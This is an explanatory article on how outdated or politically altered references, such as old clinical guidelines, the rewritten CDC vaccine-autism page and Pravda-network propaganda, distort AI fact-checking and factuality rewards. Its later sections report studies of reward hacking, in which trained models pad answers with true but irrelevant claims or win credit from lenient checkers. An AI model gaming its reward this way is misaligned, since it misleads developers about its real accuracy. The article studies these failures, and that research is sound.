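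Two partial replacements appeared. The Medical Library Association reported that ECRI would keep providing access to the material. According to The Hospitalist (2018), ECRI's new site would be free for organisations that contributed guidelines and charge others a fee. Fred Trotter, who ran a health data company, copied the whole database before the closure and posted it online. A developer could still load that database into a checker, but the newest guideline in the copy is now more than eight years old. Besides cutting a health reference's budget, the government can keep the reference online and rewrite it.

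### Medical AI and outdated guidelines

Developers are already building medical systems that rely on clinical guidelines. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) presents one that answers questions using a copy of NICE's guidelines downloaded on 16 July 2025. The copy would be easy to update because NICE provides a feed for software, but someone has to remember to update it.

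Without such a reference, models often give old advice from memory. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on questions that included 512 where the medical consensus had changed, and all eight relied on outdated knowledge. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used 721 multiple-choice questions written from successive versions of guidelines. Each question offered the current advice, the superseded advice and two wrong answers. GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the superseded advice 15% of the time.

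When Guan and colleagues asked models what older guidelines had recommended, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current versions. Judging whether a doctor treated a patient properly in 2018 requires knowing what the guidelines recommended then. In another test, the researchers varied the year in the question from 2000 to 2026 to see when the model's answer changed. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new at the right time in fewer than 4% of cases.

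One search tool raised GPT-5's score on current advice from 80% to 85%, while another lowered it to 77%. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the model had found the right guideline but had also retrieved other web pages, and they blame the conflict between the sources. Their answer key also has a dating problem, because its "current" guidelines go back as far as 2008, and the newest version in a database can still be badly out of date.

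Giving the model the right text doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes to recommendations and gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the change in 98.0% of its answers, but only 77.9% included everything that had changed. The rest left out details, such as which patients the new advice applied to, or kept part of the old recommendation.

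Some of these omissions are harmless, and 91.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically correct. But when two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, they judged 144 incomplete, and 61 of those were clinically wrong. Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated advice but did not make its answers noticeably more complete. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5 both to extract the changes and to grade the answers, which could have introduced errors, but the clinicians were somewhat stricter than GPT-5 about completeness.

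These models wrote recommendations, but a checker that retrieves two versions of a guideline has much the same task. Its developer could make mistakes about current care less likely by deleting the old version, but the checker could not then judge a claim about past treatment or explain to a patient why the advice had changed.

Chen's ARCagent, a system for answering questions about ME/CFS, keeps the conflicting guidelines and adds a register of their disagreements on graded exercise, CBT, diagnostic criteria and the name of the disease. When a question contains a trigger phrase, the program looks up the position of each guideline it has retrieved. If the positions differ, it tells the model to report both and name their sources. If no phrase matches, the program ranks the conflicting passages lower, so a patient who words the question unusually may never hear about the dispute.

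An automated judge scored ARCagent at 95.3% on Chen's test of 1,200 questions. Grok-4.20, the model ARCagent runs on, scored 91.1% without the guidelines. On questions about conflicts, ARCagent scored 92.5% and Grok alone 87.6%, while an ordinary search of the guidelines, without the full method for handling conflicts, scored 86.2%. But when three medical graduate students rated the answers, Grok alone scored 94.1% and ARCagent 93.6%, so it is doubtful that the system improves answers overall. A register is still a good idea, though it would be another reference to maintain. Someone with medical knowledge would have to update it whenever a guideline changed.

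An outdated guideline does the most harm when it is used as an answer key. MedGUIDE is a test of cancer treatment decisions based on NCCN guidelines. For *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026), experts compared the test's answers with the latest versions of those guidelines. The answers still matched for 92.2% of the liver cancer questions, but for only 43.8% of the questions on the most common type of lung cancer, whose guideline the NCCN revises four to six times a year.

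Huang and colleagues then tried eight ways of updating Qwen3-4B with newer medical knowledge, including further training and access to documents. All eight lowered its score on MedGUIDE's lung cancer questions. On a separate set of lung cancer questions with a current key, the four versions with further training all improved:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Current lung cancer key | MedGUIDE's expired key |
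|---|---|---|
| Not updated | 44.8% | 32.7% |
| Best training method | 58.4% | 23.2% |
| Other three training methods | 53.2% to 56.5% | 24.7% to 28.7% |

The current test covers how far a cancer has spread, while MedGUIDE covers treatment. Even so, a developer who had only MedGUIDE would have discarded the best version and kept the original. Using MedGUIDE's answer key as a factuality reward would be worse, because it would train the model to recommend superseded cancer care.

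Among the large commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.1% on the expired lung cancer answer key and GPT-5.4 scored 82.1%. If only 43.8% of the key's answers match current guidance, Gemini must have given a superseded answer to at least 41% of the questions. It may have learned the old guidelines thoroughly, or seen the test during training. The experts may also have counted a question as outdated when the old answer was still the best option listed. Huang and colleagues don't say which explanation is right, and a hospital choosing between these models couldn't tell from their MedGUIDE scores.

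## The CDC vaccine page, changed by the government that owns it

On 19 November 2025, the US government rewrote a page on vaccines and autism on the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, without any new study to justify the change. Many developers would put the CDC on an allowlist, a fixed list of sources that may count as evidence, and would have had little reason to look at the page again.

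### What the page said before and after

The old page opened with a statement that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. Below it, in large type, was the sentence "Vaccines do not cause autism." The Los Angeles Times' *CDC replaces website on vaccines and autism with false and misleading statements* reports that the rest of the page summarised some of the CDC's own research, none of which had found a causal link.

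The new page began by calling that sentence "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". It also accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link, and pointed out that autism diagnoses had risen along with the number of vaccines given to infants. Many researchers attribute the rise to a broader definition of autism and better monitoring. The CDC also took scientific reviews of vaccines off its website, according to CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.)

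The old heading stayed, with an asterisk. According to a footnote, the CDC kept it because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. The chair, Bill Cassidy, is a Republican and a physician who had cast the deciding vote to advance Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s nomination as health secretary. Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, had promised him that the statement would remain.

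### Who changed it

CDC officials told reporters that political appointees at the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the CDC, had devised the new text. The appointees then told an employee in the acting director's office to publish it. CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* reports that such changes had previously been made only in consultation with specialists at two CDC centres, one for developmental disabilities and one for immunisation, but that nobody consulted them this time. Kennedy later told the New York Times that he had ordered the change himself.

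The department called the change a "common-sense update". Its spokesman, Andrew Nixon, argued that studies had not definitively ruled out a link between vaccines and autism, and that health agencies had dismissed research suggesting ways vaccines might cause it. Fortune (2025) reported that Kennedy conceded more, acknowledging that studies had found no link with the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine or with thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, but said the research still had gaps.

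The change to the CDC page is a less clear case of capture than Croatian Wikipedia. Kennedy runs the department lawfully, and an elected president appointed him. But the CDC had a review procedure, and his appointees bypassed it to publish a claim he had made for years before taking office. That is closer to capture than xAI's control of Grokipedia, which never had independent reviewers to bypass.

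### What the studies can and can't rule out

According to the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, researchers in seven countries have done more than 40 high-quality studies of vaccines and autism since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people. The studies found no link between the two. The idea of a link goes back to a 1998 paper on the MMR vaccine that was fraudulent and has since been retracted.

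The best argument for Kennedy's position is that much of this research concerns MMR and thimerosal, while the old heading covered all vaccines. But the evidence against a link between autism and other vaccine ingredients had been getting stronger. In July 2025, four months before the change, a Danish study of about 1.2 million children found no such link for the aluminium salts in several infant vaccines.

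The phrase "not ruled out" is also true of almost anything. Suppose researchers follow $n$ vaccinated and $n$ unvaccinated children and find exactly the same autism rate, $p$, in both groups. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates still extends in each direction by

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a rate of 3% and a million children in each group, this comes to about 4.7 cases per 10,000 children. The study therefore could not rule out that vaccines caused up to 4.7 of every 300 cases, or about 1.6%. With a hundred times as many children, the limit would fall to about 0.16%, but no study is large enough to bring it to zero. Real studies don't have two neat, equal groups, and they have other sources of error, so absolute proof is even less attainable.

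So the new sentence can be literally true and still mislead parents, who will reasonably take it to mean that scientists think a link is plausible. By the same standard, the CDC couldn't rule out any vaccine as a cause of any illness.

### The same claims on two dates

A checker that trusts the CDC and retrieves the opening of the page would probably return these verdicts:

| Claim | 18 November 2025 | 20 November 2025 |
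|---|---|---|
| Vaccines do not cause autism | Supported | Not enough information |
| Studies have not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism | Refuted | Supported |
| Health authorities have ignored studies that support a link | Not enough information | Supported |

FActScore would mark the first claim "not supported" on the second date. A less careful checker might call it refuted, although the new page never states that vaccines cause autism. If a developer used these verdicts as a factuality reward, a model that kept giving the scientifically accurate answer would start losing points as soon as the page changed.

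Cassidy had negotiated the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism", and its footnote was at the bottom of the page. A checker that retrieved the heading without the footnote might therefore mark that claim as supported, for the wrong reason. If it retrieved both the heading and the new opening, it would have two contradictory statements from the same page.

Other federal pages also contradicted the new text. CBS News found that health agency pages on autism and vaccines had not changed by early the next afternoon. In The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* (2025), Maureen Durkin, an epidemiologist at the University of Wisconsin, said most of the CDC's other information on autism was still accurate. A checker that searched every government site could therefore have returned either verdict, depending on which page ranked first.

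A rule that accepts all government websites can't detect the change to the CDC page, because the page kept the same address and owner. The rule is common. Consumer Reports advises people to tell chatbots to use only major medical institutions, government websites and studies in reputable journals. That is decent advice, but the institutions and journals would help expose a bad government page only if the chatbot compared it with them. A developer could also store a copy of each trusted page and have a person review any change. This would have caught the CDC's new wording within a day, though the reviewer would still have needed to know whether a new study justified it.

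### A page edited to win votes

The CDC changed the page again in July 2026, replacing the footnote about Cassidy with a note that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism and that the department would update the page as reliable evidence appeared. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that everything else stayed the same. The sentence about studies not having ruled out a link was still there, according to CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee*. Cassidy called the edit a "sign of good faith" and agreed to support Erica Schwartz, the administration's nominee to run the CDC. Schwartz would not commit to removing the sentence, according to Gounder's *The CDC Nominee Who Hasn’t Read the CDC Website*.

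Both the original footnote and its replacement came out of negotiations over a Senate vote. It's good that an outside politician could get a correction, but Cassidy had leverage only while the administration needed him.

The July edit to the footnote also left in place a citation to a retracted 2010 study, in which boys who had received the hepatitis B vaccine were more likely to have an autism diagnosis. The study's publisher had retracted it in May 2026, after an independent statistician found "fundamental methodological flaws". NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reported that the citation was still there two months later, next to a description of an older government review that had judged the study reliable.

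People outside government can file a formal request for correction. Erica Larson, a scientist with a doctorate in pharmacology and toxicology, filed one that went through the page's statements and demanded that the page be removed. Federal law requires agencies to have a process for these requests, but the health department handles those about its own websites, so Larson was in effect asking Kennedy's department to overrule him.

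Kennedy had promised that new research would identify the causes of autism. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that by August 2026 this research had produced no evidence of a link with vaccines. President Trump nevertheless publicly blamed vaccines for the rise in autism and ordered changes to the childhood vaccine schedule that month.

### What the chatbots answered

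On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini and Musk's Grok. It is billed as answering "only from official government sources", so it has the same weakness as a checker with a government allowlist. The same day, Kennedy, who runs agencies that America.gov cites, told a health conference that AI could give patients a second opinion better informed than any doctor's.

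In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (2026), Céline Gounder, an epidemiologist and CBS News's medical correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. She found that it got some right and some wrong. One doctor's questions in the chatbot's first two days can show that errors occur but not how common they are, especially as its answers were changing by the hour.

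America.gov did contradict the president on at least one vaccine claim. In August, Trump had said that the United States was requiring "72 jabs" for children. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, found that America.gov's answer rejected this, stating that the CDC issues guidance for clinicians and does not require 72 shots, and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. It also contradicted him on grocery prices and inflation, with figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

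Different agencies maintain different official sources, so a chatbot that relies only on those sources can still be accurate where the agency has kept its independence. The statistics bureau kept publishing unwelcome numbers even though Trump fired its head in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. But on autism and vaccines, the relevant source was the CDC page that Kennedy had ordered rewritten.

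Some of the useful answers soon disappeared, at least for a while. On 29 September the chatbot told users that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election. The next day it declined to answer the same question, calling it "political commentary", according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Later that day, some users could get the answers again.

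The evidence doesn't establish Legum's accusation that the administration engaged in censorship. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reports that colleagues in different states got different answers on the same morning, and that rewording a question could change the result. A former government technology official suggested that the models might be treating such questions as borderline, that Gemini and Grok might handle them differently, or that the site was reusing stored answers. Any of these would explain the pattern, as would a hurried change to the chatbot's instructions. The public can't see those instructions, and the agency responsible didn't immediately answer questions about them.

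ChatGPT, which isn't limited to official sources, did well when staff at the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics tested it. They asked whether to vaccinate a child against measles, whether the vaccine could cause autism and how to justify a refusal to a doctor. Ross (2026), in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, reports that ChatGPT's answers strongly recommended vaccination, cited the CDC's two-dose schedule and explained that the best available evidence shows the vaccine does not cause autism. When the staff asked for papers on the vaccine's health risks, the answer included a promise to separate real side effects from retracted findings, but no papers.

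This is mildly reassuring, because ChatGPT used the CDC for the doses without adopting its position on autism. But the test was informal, and it asked about the one vaccine for which even Kennedy accepts that studies have found no link. A question about hepatitis B would have been harder, because the CDC page cites a study against that vaccine. The model may also have answered from memory. Before the page changed, GPT-4 was already saying that no credible evidence linked vaccines to autism, according to Vaccines Today's *Vaccine information*. A model that learned the old consensus from thousands of documents can keep giving the same answer after one page is altered, but a checker told to follow that page is supposed to adopt its new position.

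### What the wording did to readers

Robert Böhm, a psychologist at the University of Vienna, and colleagues tested the wording on 2,989 American adults for a study in *Science*. One group read the old CDC statement, a second read Kennedy's version and a third read neither. All three groups then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with statements about vaccines, science and government.

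According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, people who read the new version judged vaccines to be riskier, were less inclined to get recommended ones, trusted the CDC less, and engaged in more conspiracy-based reasoning. The effect was similar whatever their politics. The survey didn't track how many people later skipped a vaccine, and an effect from one reading may fade.

The CDC's statement made the readers more afraid of vaccines even though they lost some trust in the CDC. A chatbot that repeats the statement in its own words may do more harm, because readers who distrust the CDC might not realise the answer came from the agency.

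### Where doctors and states went instead

For thirty years John Snyder, a paediatrician in Massachusetts, looked up research on the CDC's website and sent worried parents there. He now calls it "a completely unreputable source of information". *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many paediatricians feel the same and that some are writing their own material. Snyder began losing trust in the CDC before the autism page changed. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed every member of the agency's vaccine advisory committee and appointed replacements, some of them prominent sceptics.

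The main alternative is the American Academy of Pediatrics, which publishes its own childhood vaccine schedule. Durkin told The Transmitter that health insurers increasingly follow its recommendations. States have also formed groups to issue joint advice, including one on the West Coast and one in the Northeast. According to press reports collected by Viral Truths, a vaccine information site, in October 2026 New York and Vermont joined more than a dozen states that were suing over Kennedy's vaccine decisions, and an appeals court heard arguments about a ruling that had blocked his appointees from the advisory committee.

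With several references, no single official can change all of them, but some claims become harder to check. In January 2026 the CDC stopped recommending the rotavirus vaccine for every infant and left the decision to parents and their doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics continued to recommend it for all. A checker would then have marked "All infants should get the rotavirus vaccine" as supported if it used the academy's schedule, but not if it used the CDC's. The claim can't be settled without specifying whose recommendation it refers to, and most parents don't specify that when they ask. A family that moves between states may get different advice from two health departments without learning why.

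The substitutes also can't replace everything the CDC does. Snyder used to read its weekly outbreak reports and check its vaccine advice for foreign travel. A medical society can write a vaccine schedule from published studies, but it has no national system for collecting case reports, so it will probably keep using the CDC's numbers while rejecting its advice. Vaccine manufacturers are among the academy's donors, and Kennedy has used this to attack its recommendations. The donations are a fair reason to check the academy's schedule against other countries' schedules, but they don't explain why researchers in seven countries reached the same conclusion about autism.

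### Federal rules for "truth-seeking" AI

The government also sets accuracy requirements for the AI it buys. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars it from manipulating answers in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas, such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

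In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance requiring agencies to write the two principles into their contracts. Agencies must also get documents from vendors explaining how a model works and what it is for, and a way for users to report bad answers. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, so new federal contracts for language models should now include these requirements. Each agency judges whether its own vendors comply. If it ends a contract because a vendor won't fix a violation, the order allows it to charge the vendor for shutting the system down.

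There is a reasonable case for the rule. Any buyer may ask for accurate software, and few people would object to the wording of the first principle. The rule also responds to a real failure. In 2024, Google's image generator produced historically absurd pictures, including racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Vendors can meet much of the requirement by disclosing their documents, which is a lighter burden than passing a government test of what is true.

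The order names no reference for factual claims, but an official who has to decide whether a model is truthful will need one. Suppose the health department buys a chatbot that tells parents vaccines do not cause autism. The vendor could defend this answer with 40 studies and the order's words about scientific inquiry. The department could reply that its official position is that a link has not been ruled out, and that the model has failed to acknowledge uncertainty. Kennedy's sentence closely fits the order's principle on acknowledging uncertainty. The order applies that principle only where *reliable* information is incomplete or contradictory, which ought to favour the vendor, but the department, as the customer, decides what is reliable.

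A vendor might avoid the argument by making its model decline the question, as America.gov did with the 2020 election. It might also change the model it sells to everyone, because keeping a separate version for the government costs money. But America.gov runs on two commercial models, and on its first day, 14 months after the president signed the order, its answers contradicted him. At least until then, the rule had not made those models repeat whatever he said.

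## Web search as the reference for training models to be factual

A decent reason to check claims against search results is that no official can rewrite the whole web the way Kennedy's appointees rewrote one CDC page. But anyone can publish a page, and one company, usually Google, decides which pages a checker retrieves. Google ranks those pages without correcting them, and it can change the ranking without consulting the people who use it as evidence.

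Developers now use search results to train models as well as to test them. A checker searches the web for each claim in a practice answer, and the training program turns the verdicts into a factuality reward. If the search results are wrong, the model learns the error and keeps it even after the pages change.

### Flooding the web with propaganda

Pravda (Russian for "truth") is a Moscow-based network of websites that published 3.6 million pro-Kremlin articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, argue that its real audience is chatbots and the crawlers that feed them. They tested ten leading chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites, and found that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network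 floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48% of answers, and 18% were inconclusive. Danshyna (2025), in *Don't ask ChatGPT*, reports that the audit covered 15 false narratives and that seven of the chatbots cited the network's sites.

A later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found much less of this. The researchers repeatedly put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, collecting 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited the network, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed.

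The researchers attributed the citations to "data voids", subjects that reputable sources barely cover. Of the 34 answers that cited the Pravda network, 14 responded to NewsGuard's narrow prompts and 20 to prompts the researchers had matched to details in its stories. The chatbots used good pages when they existed, and none of the 34 answers responded to the three prompts about falsehoods that major news outlets had already debunked.

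Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for withholding the full list of prompts used in its audit, choosing obscure questions, and counting claims that chatbots flagged as disinformation together with claims they repeated. The first two complaints are fair, but the third seems inconsistent with the published breakdown, which counts debunked claims separately.

The two explanations are also more compatible than the study's title suggests. A network that publishes millions of articles will cover many subjects that no newspaper covers, and the researchers concede that someone may create a data void on purpose. It makes little difference to a checker whether the propagandist reached it deliberately or by chance.

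Tests from 2026 support the idea that coverage matters most. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which rates news sites, commissioned a study of subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. But chatbots did "surprisingly well" in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which used 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. The results of a study by the think tank Demos fell between these two. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six of the 3,000 answers in the Demos study supported claims from a sanctioned Russian outlet, while 52% refuted them. Each group picked its own subjects, so none of these figures is a general error rate.

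A checker is in one way more exposed to data voids than a chatbot, because it searches for each atomic claim separately. A broad question becomes dozens of narrow searches, the kind that brought up Pravda's pages. But a factuality reward can reinforce a falsehood only if the model has already produced it in a practice answer, so propaganda is probably a smaller problem for training than ordinary outdated pages.

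As with Grokipedia, blocking the network's addresses wouldn't stop other sites from repeating its claims. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had cited the network's pages.

### How Meta turns search results into a reward

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, to write accurate long answers. The model wrote four answers to each practice question. A larger Llama model extracted the claims from each answer and checked them against Google results. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers that scored above the average of the four and less likely to produce the others.

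An answer in the wrong format scored −1. Any other answer scored

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{preferred to the baseline answer}]$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that the search results support. The first term is close to the share of supported claims. The added 1 prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims. It also slightly favours longer answers, because an answer with only one claim scores 1/2 on this term if the claim is correct, while an answer with fifty claims, all correct, scores 50/51.

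The second term rewards detail, but because of the logarithm, each further supported claim adds less than the one before. The last term equals $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original, untrained model, and zero otherwise. The developer sets $\lambda$ and $\mu$, the weights on detail and preference.

On average over six tests, the share of unsupported claims fell from 55.0% to 31.9%, which the paper reports as a 23.1-point reduction in hallucination. The answers also contained 23% more supported claims. Chen and colleagues got this result with $\lambda$ set to zero, so the detail term had no effect on their main model.

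They also tried other versions of the reward:

| What the reward counted | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and preference (main model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
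| All three ($\lambda$ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model in the third row has the highest share of supported claims, but its answers did worst when compared with the original model's. It had learned to add true, general statements that didn't address the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model answered that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. This is reward hacking, which means raising the score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure.

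Chen and colleagues also warn that rewarding accuracy alone can teach a model to say less, since one safe fact is easier to get right than fifty. In the second row, the number of supported claims rose instead. But an earlier training stage, in which the model imitated its own most accurate answers, cut supported claims by about a quarter.

### Training and testing with the same search engine

The evaluation used VeriScore, which has the same design as the checker used in training and also took its evidence from Google Search. Chen and colleagues deliberately used different models to extract and judge the claims for the evaluation, so the improvement isn't just a result of exploiting weaknesses in one checking model. But if Google's results were wrong about something, the training reward and the final test would both have favoured the same wrong answer.

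No people checked the results because it would have cost too much. The paper acknowledges this, as well as the risk that the model has adapted to the quirks of its checker. Even so, most of the gain is probably real. The model started with 55% of its claims unsupported, so it had many real mistakes to fix, and outdated web pages can't plausibly explain a change of 23 points. If a model were already right 98% of the time, a much larger share of its penalties would come from errors in the reference.

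The method doesn't help every model. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained several models with a VeriScore reward to compare against their own technique. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to 68.0 on VeriScore's combined measure of accuracy and detail. Qwen3-14B gained less than two points, while Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B got slightly worse. These scores again came from VeriScore, so they have the same blind spot.

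### Training towards an outdated page

Suppose a medical society has changed the recommended dose of a drug, but the pages that Google ranks highest still give the old one. The model has seen the new dose in its training data. It writes two answers of ten claims each, identical except that one gives the old dose and the other the new one. The search results support the other nine claims.

The outdated answer scores 10/11 (0.909) on the first term of Meta's reward, while the corrected answer scores 9/11 (0.818), so training favours the outdated answer.

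A third answer could leave out the dose and make only the nine supported claims. It would score 9/10, or 0.900, almost as high as the outdated answer and far higher than the corrected one. So a model that knows the correction can avoid most of the penalty by leaving out the dose, and a developer looking at the score would see only an improvement in accuracy.

The penalty for the correct answer also grows as that answer becomes rarer among the practice answers. If three of four give the old dose and one gives the new one, the average score is 0.886. The corrected answer falls 0.068 below that average, while each outdated answer is only 0.023 above it.

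The preference term could in theory make the corrected answer score higher, because at $\mu$ = 0.1 it adds slightly more than the 0.091 gap between the two answers. But the judge compares each answer with the original model's, not with the other practice answers, so the two will usually both win or both lose. The judge in Meta's training was also Llama-3.1-8B, which could be expected to pick the answer with the new dose only if its training data included that dose.

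A month later, Google may rank the society's new page first, but the developer will have finished training by then. A model that answers from memory will keep giving the old dose or none.

### When the checking model is wrong

In the dose example, the checker applied its evidence correctly, but the evidence was wrong. A checker can also misread good evidence, and most research on imperfect rewards is about that kind of error. A stronger checking model should misread evidence less often, but it won't help when the page itself is wrong, and it may follow that page more faithfully.

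In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a weak checking model affects training. They rewarded a model for meeting the criteria in a rubric, a list of what a good answer to a particular medical or science question should contain. During training, one language model decided whether each answer met the criteria. Afterwards, three stronger models judged the same answers against the same rubrics, so any disagreement came from the checking, not the rubric.

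With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the trained model increasingly earned credit it didn't deserve. At each stage of training, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly marked as met were rejected by all three stronger judges. That share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a better checker, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Typical mistakes included giving full credit when an answer met only one of two requirements or merely discussed the right topic.

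The judges were still language models and could share the checker's mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using a task where a program can calculate the true score exactly. A small model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. Each case has ten features, such as the user's role, and only 124,416 combinations are possible, so the program can work out which features mattered.

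One deliberately generous checker accepted any list of features that was enough to determine the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three mattered. On new cases the checker gave it 0.940 out of 1, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Models trained with the exact checker reached 0.838 and 0.905. The harm recurred in all ten repeat runs with other software and settings, but it was much smaller, and in some runs it was within the noise.

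The damage from random mistakes was less predictable. When the checker misread each feature with 5% probability, the model still reached 0.821, but at 15% it ended below where it had started. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend a checker that errs on the strict side when a developer has to choose. This is sensible for misread evidence, but a strict fact-checker would be more likely to reject a true correction that few pages mention.

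Another remedy is to give doubtful verdicts less weight. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, remove the sentence of evidence most relevant to a claim and run the checker again. If the verdict hardly moves, the checker probably wasn't relying on the evidence. The weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\Delta - 0.16)/0.2}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in a score that runs from −1 (contradicted) to +1 (supported), and 0.16 was a typical change in their data. A verdict that doesn't change at all gets a weight of 0.31. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, dropping these weights lowered the average score on four hallucination benchmarks from 25.4 to 24.4, so the benefit is real but modest.

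This method treats its evidence from Wikipedia as correct, which would make matters worse in the dose example. Suppose the checker scores the new dose at −0.9 because an old page contradicts it, and at 0 without that page. Then $\Delta$ is 0.9 and the weight is 0.98, so the program would treat the wrong verdict as one of its most reliable.

### When the reference is wrong

Arunkumar and colleagues also directly tested a stale reference by deleting one rule from the checker's copy of the access rules, as if somebody had forgotten to update it. Deleting the most important rule from one set changed 10.1% of all decisions. Yet the two models trained this way reached true scores of 0.875 and 0.840, about the same as those trained with the exact checker.

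The likely reason is that training depends on how answers rank against each other, and the missing rule rarely changed the ranking. The checker scored the models much too low, but lowering every answer's score equally does no harm. In the dose example, however, the stale page reverses the ranking.

The result is reassuring about the models' general skills, but it is little evidence that they learned particular facts correctly. The researchers scored the models on four sets of rules that they hadn't used in training, so the test couldn't have revealed whether a model had learned something false about one of the training sets. For example, a model that learns an outdated dose repeats it whenever somebody asks about the drug.

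Mahmoud and colleagues studied a different fault, a reference that leaves things out. Even after training with the stronger checker, judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. Completeness improved by about one point on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness dropped by 0.85. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for being correct or for leaving something out. The model added more claims, and more of them were false. A better checking model can't fix this, because the rubrics have no criteria for those errors.

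A developer can also avoid live search. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents CorVer, which counts how often the two main names or terms in a sentence appear near each other in a fixed copy of Wikipedia. A sentence loses 0.2 if they never do, loses 0.1 if they do one to four times, and gains 0.1 if they do twenty or more times. The final answer gets a separate reward based on an answer key.

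Nobody can influence this reward by publishing a new page. Training with it took between a fifth and a tenth as long as with four rival methods, and accuracy improved for all six models on all five tests. Those tests used answer keys instead of the word counts, so they are better evidence than a score from the checker used in training. However, Wikipedia is also a major source for at least one of the keys, SimpleQA's.

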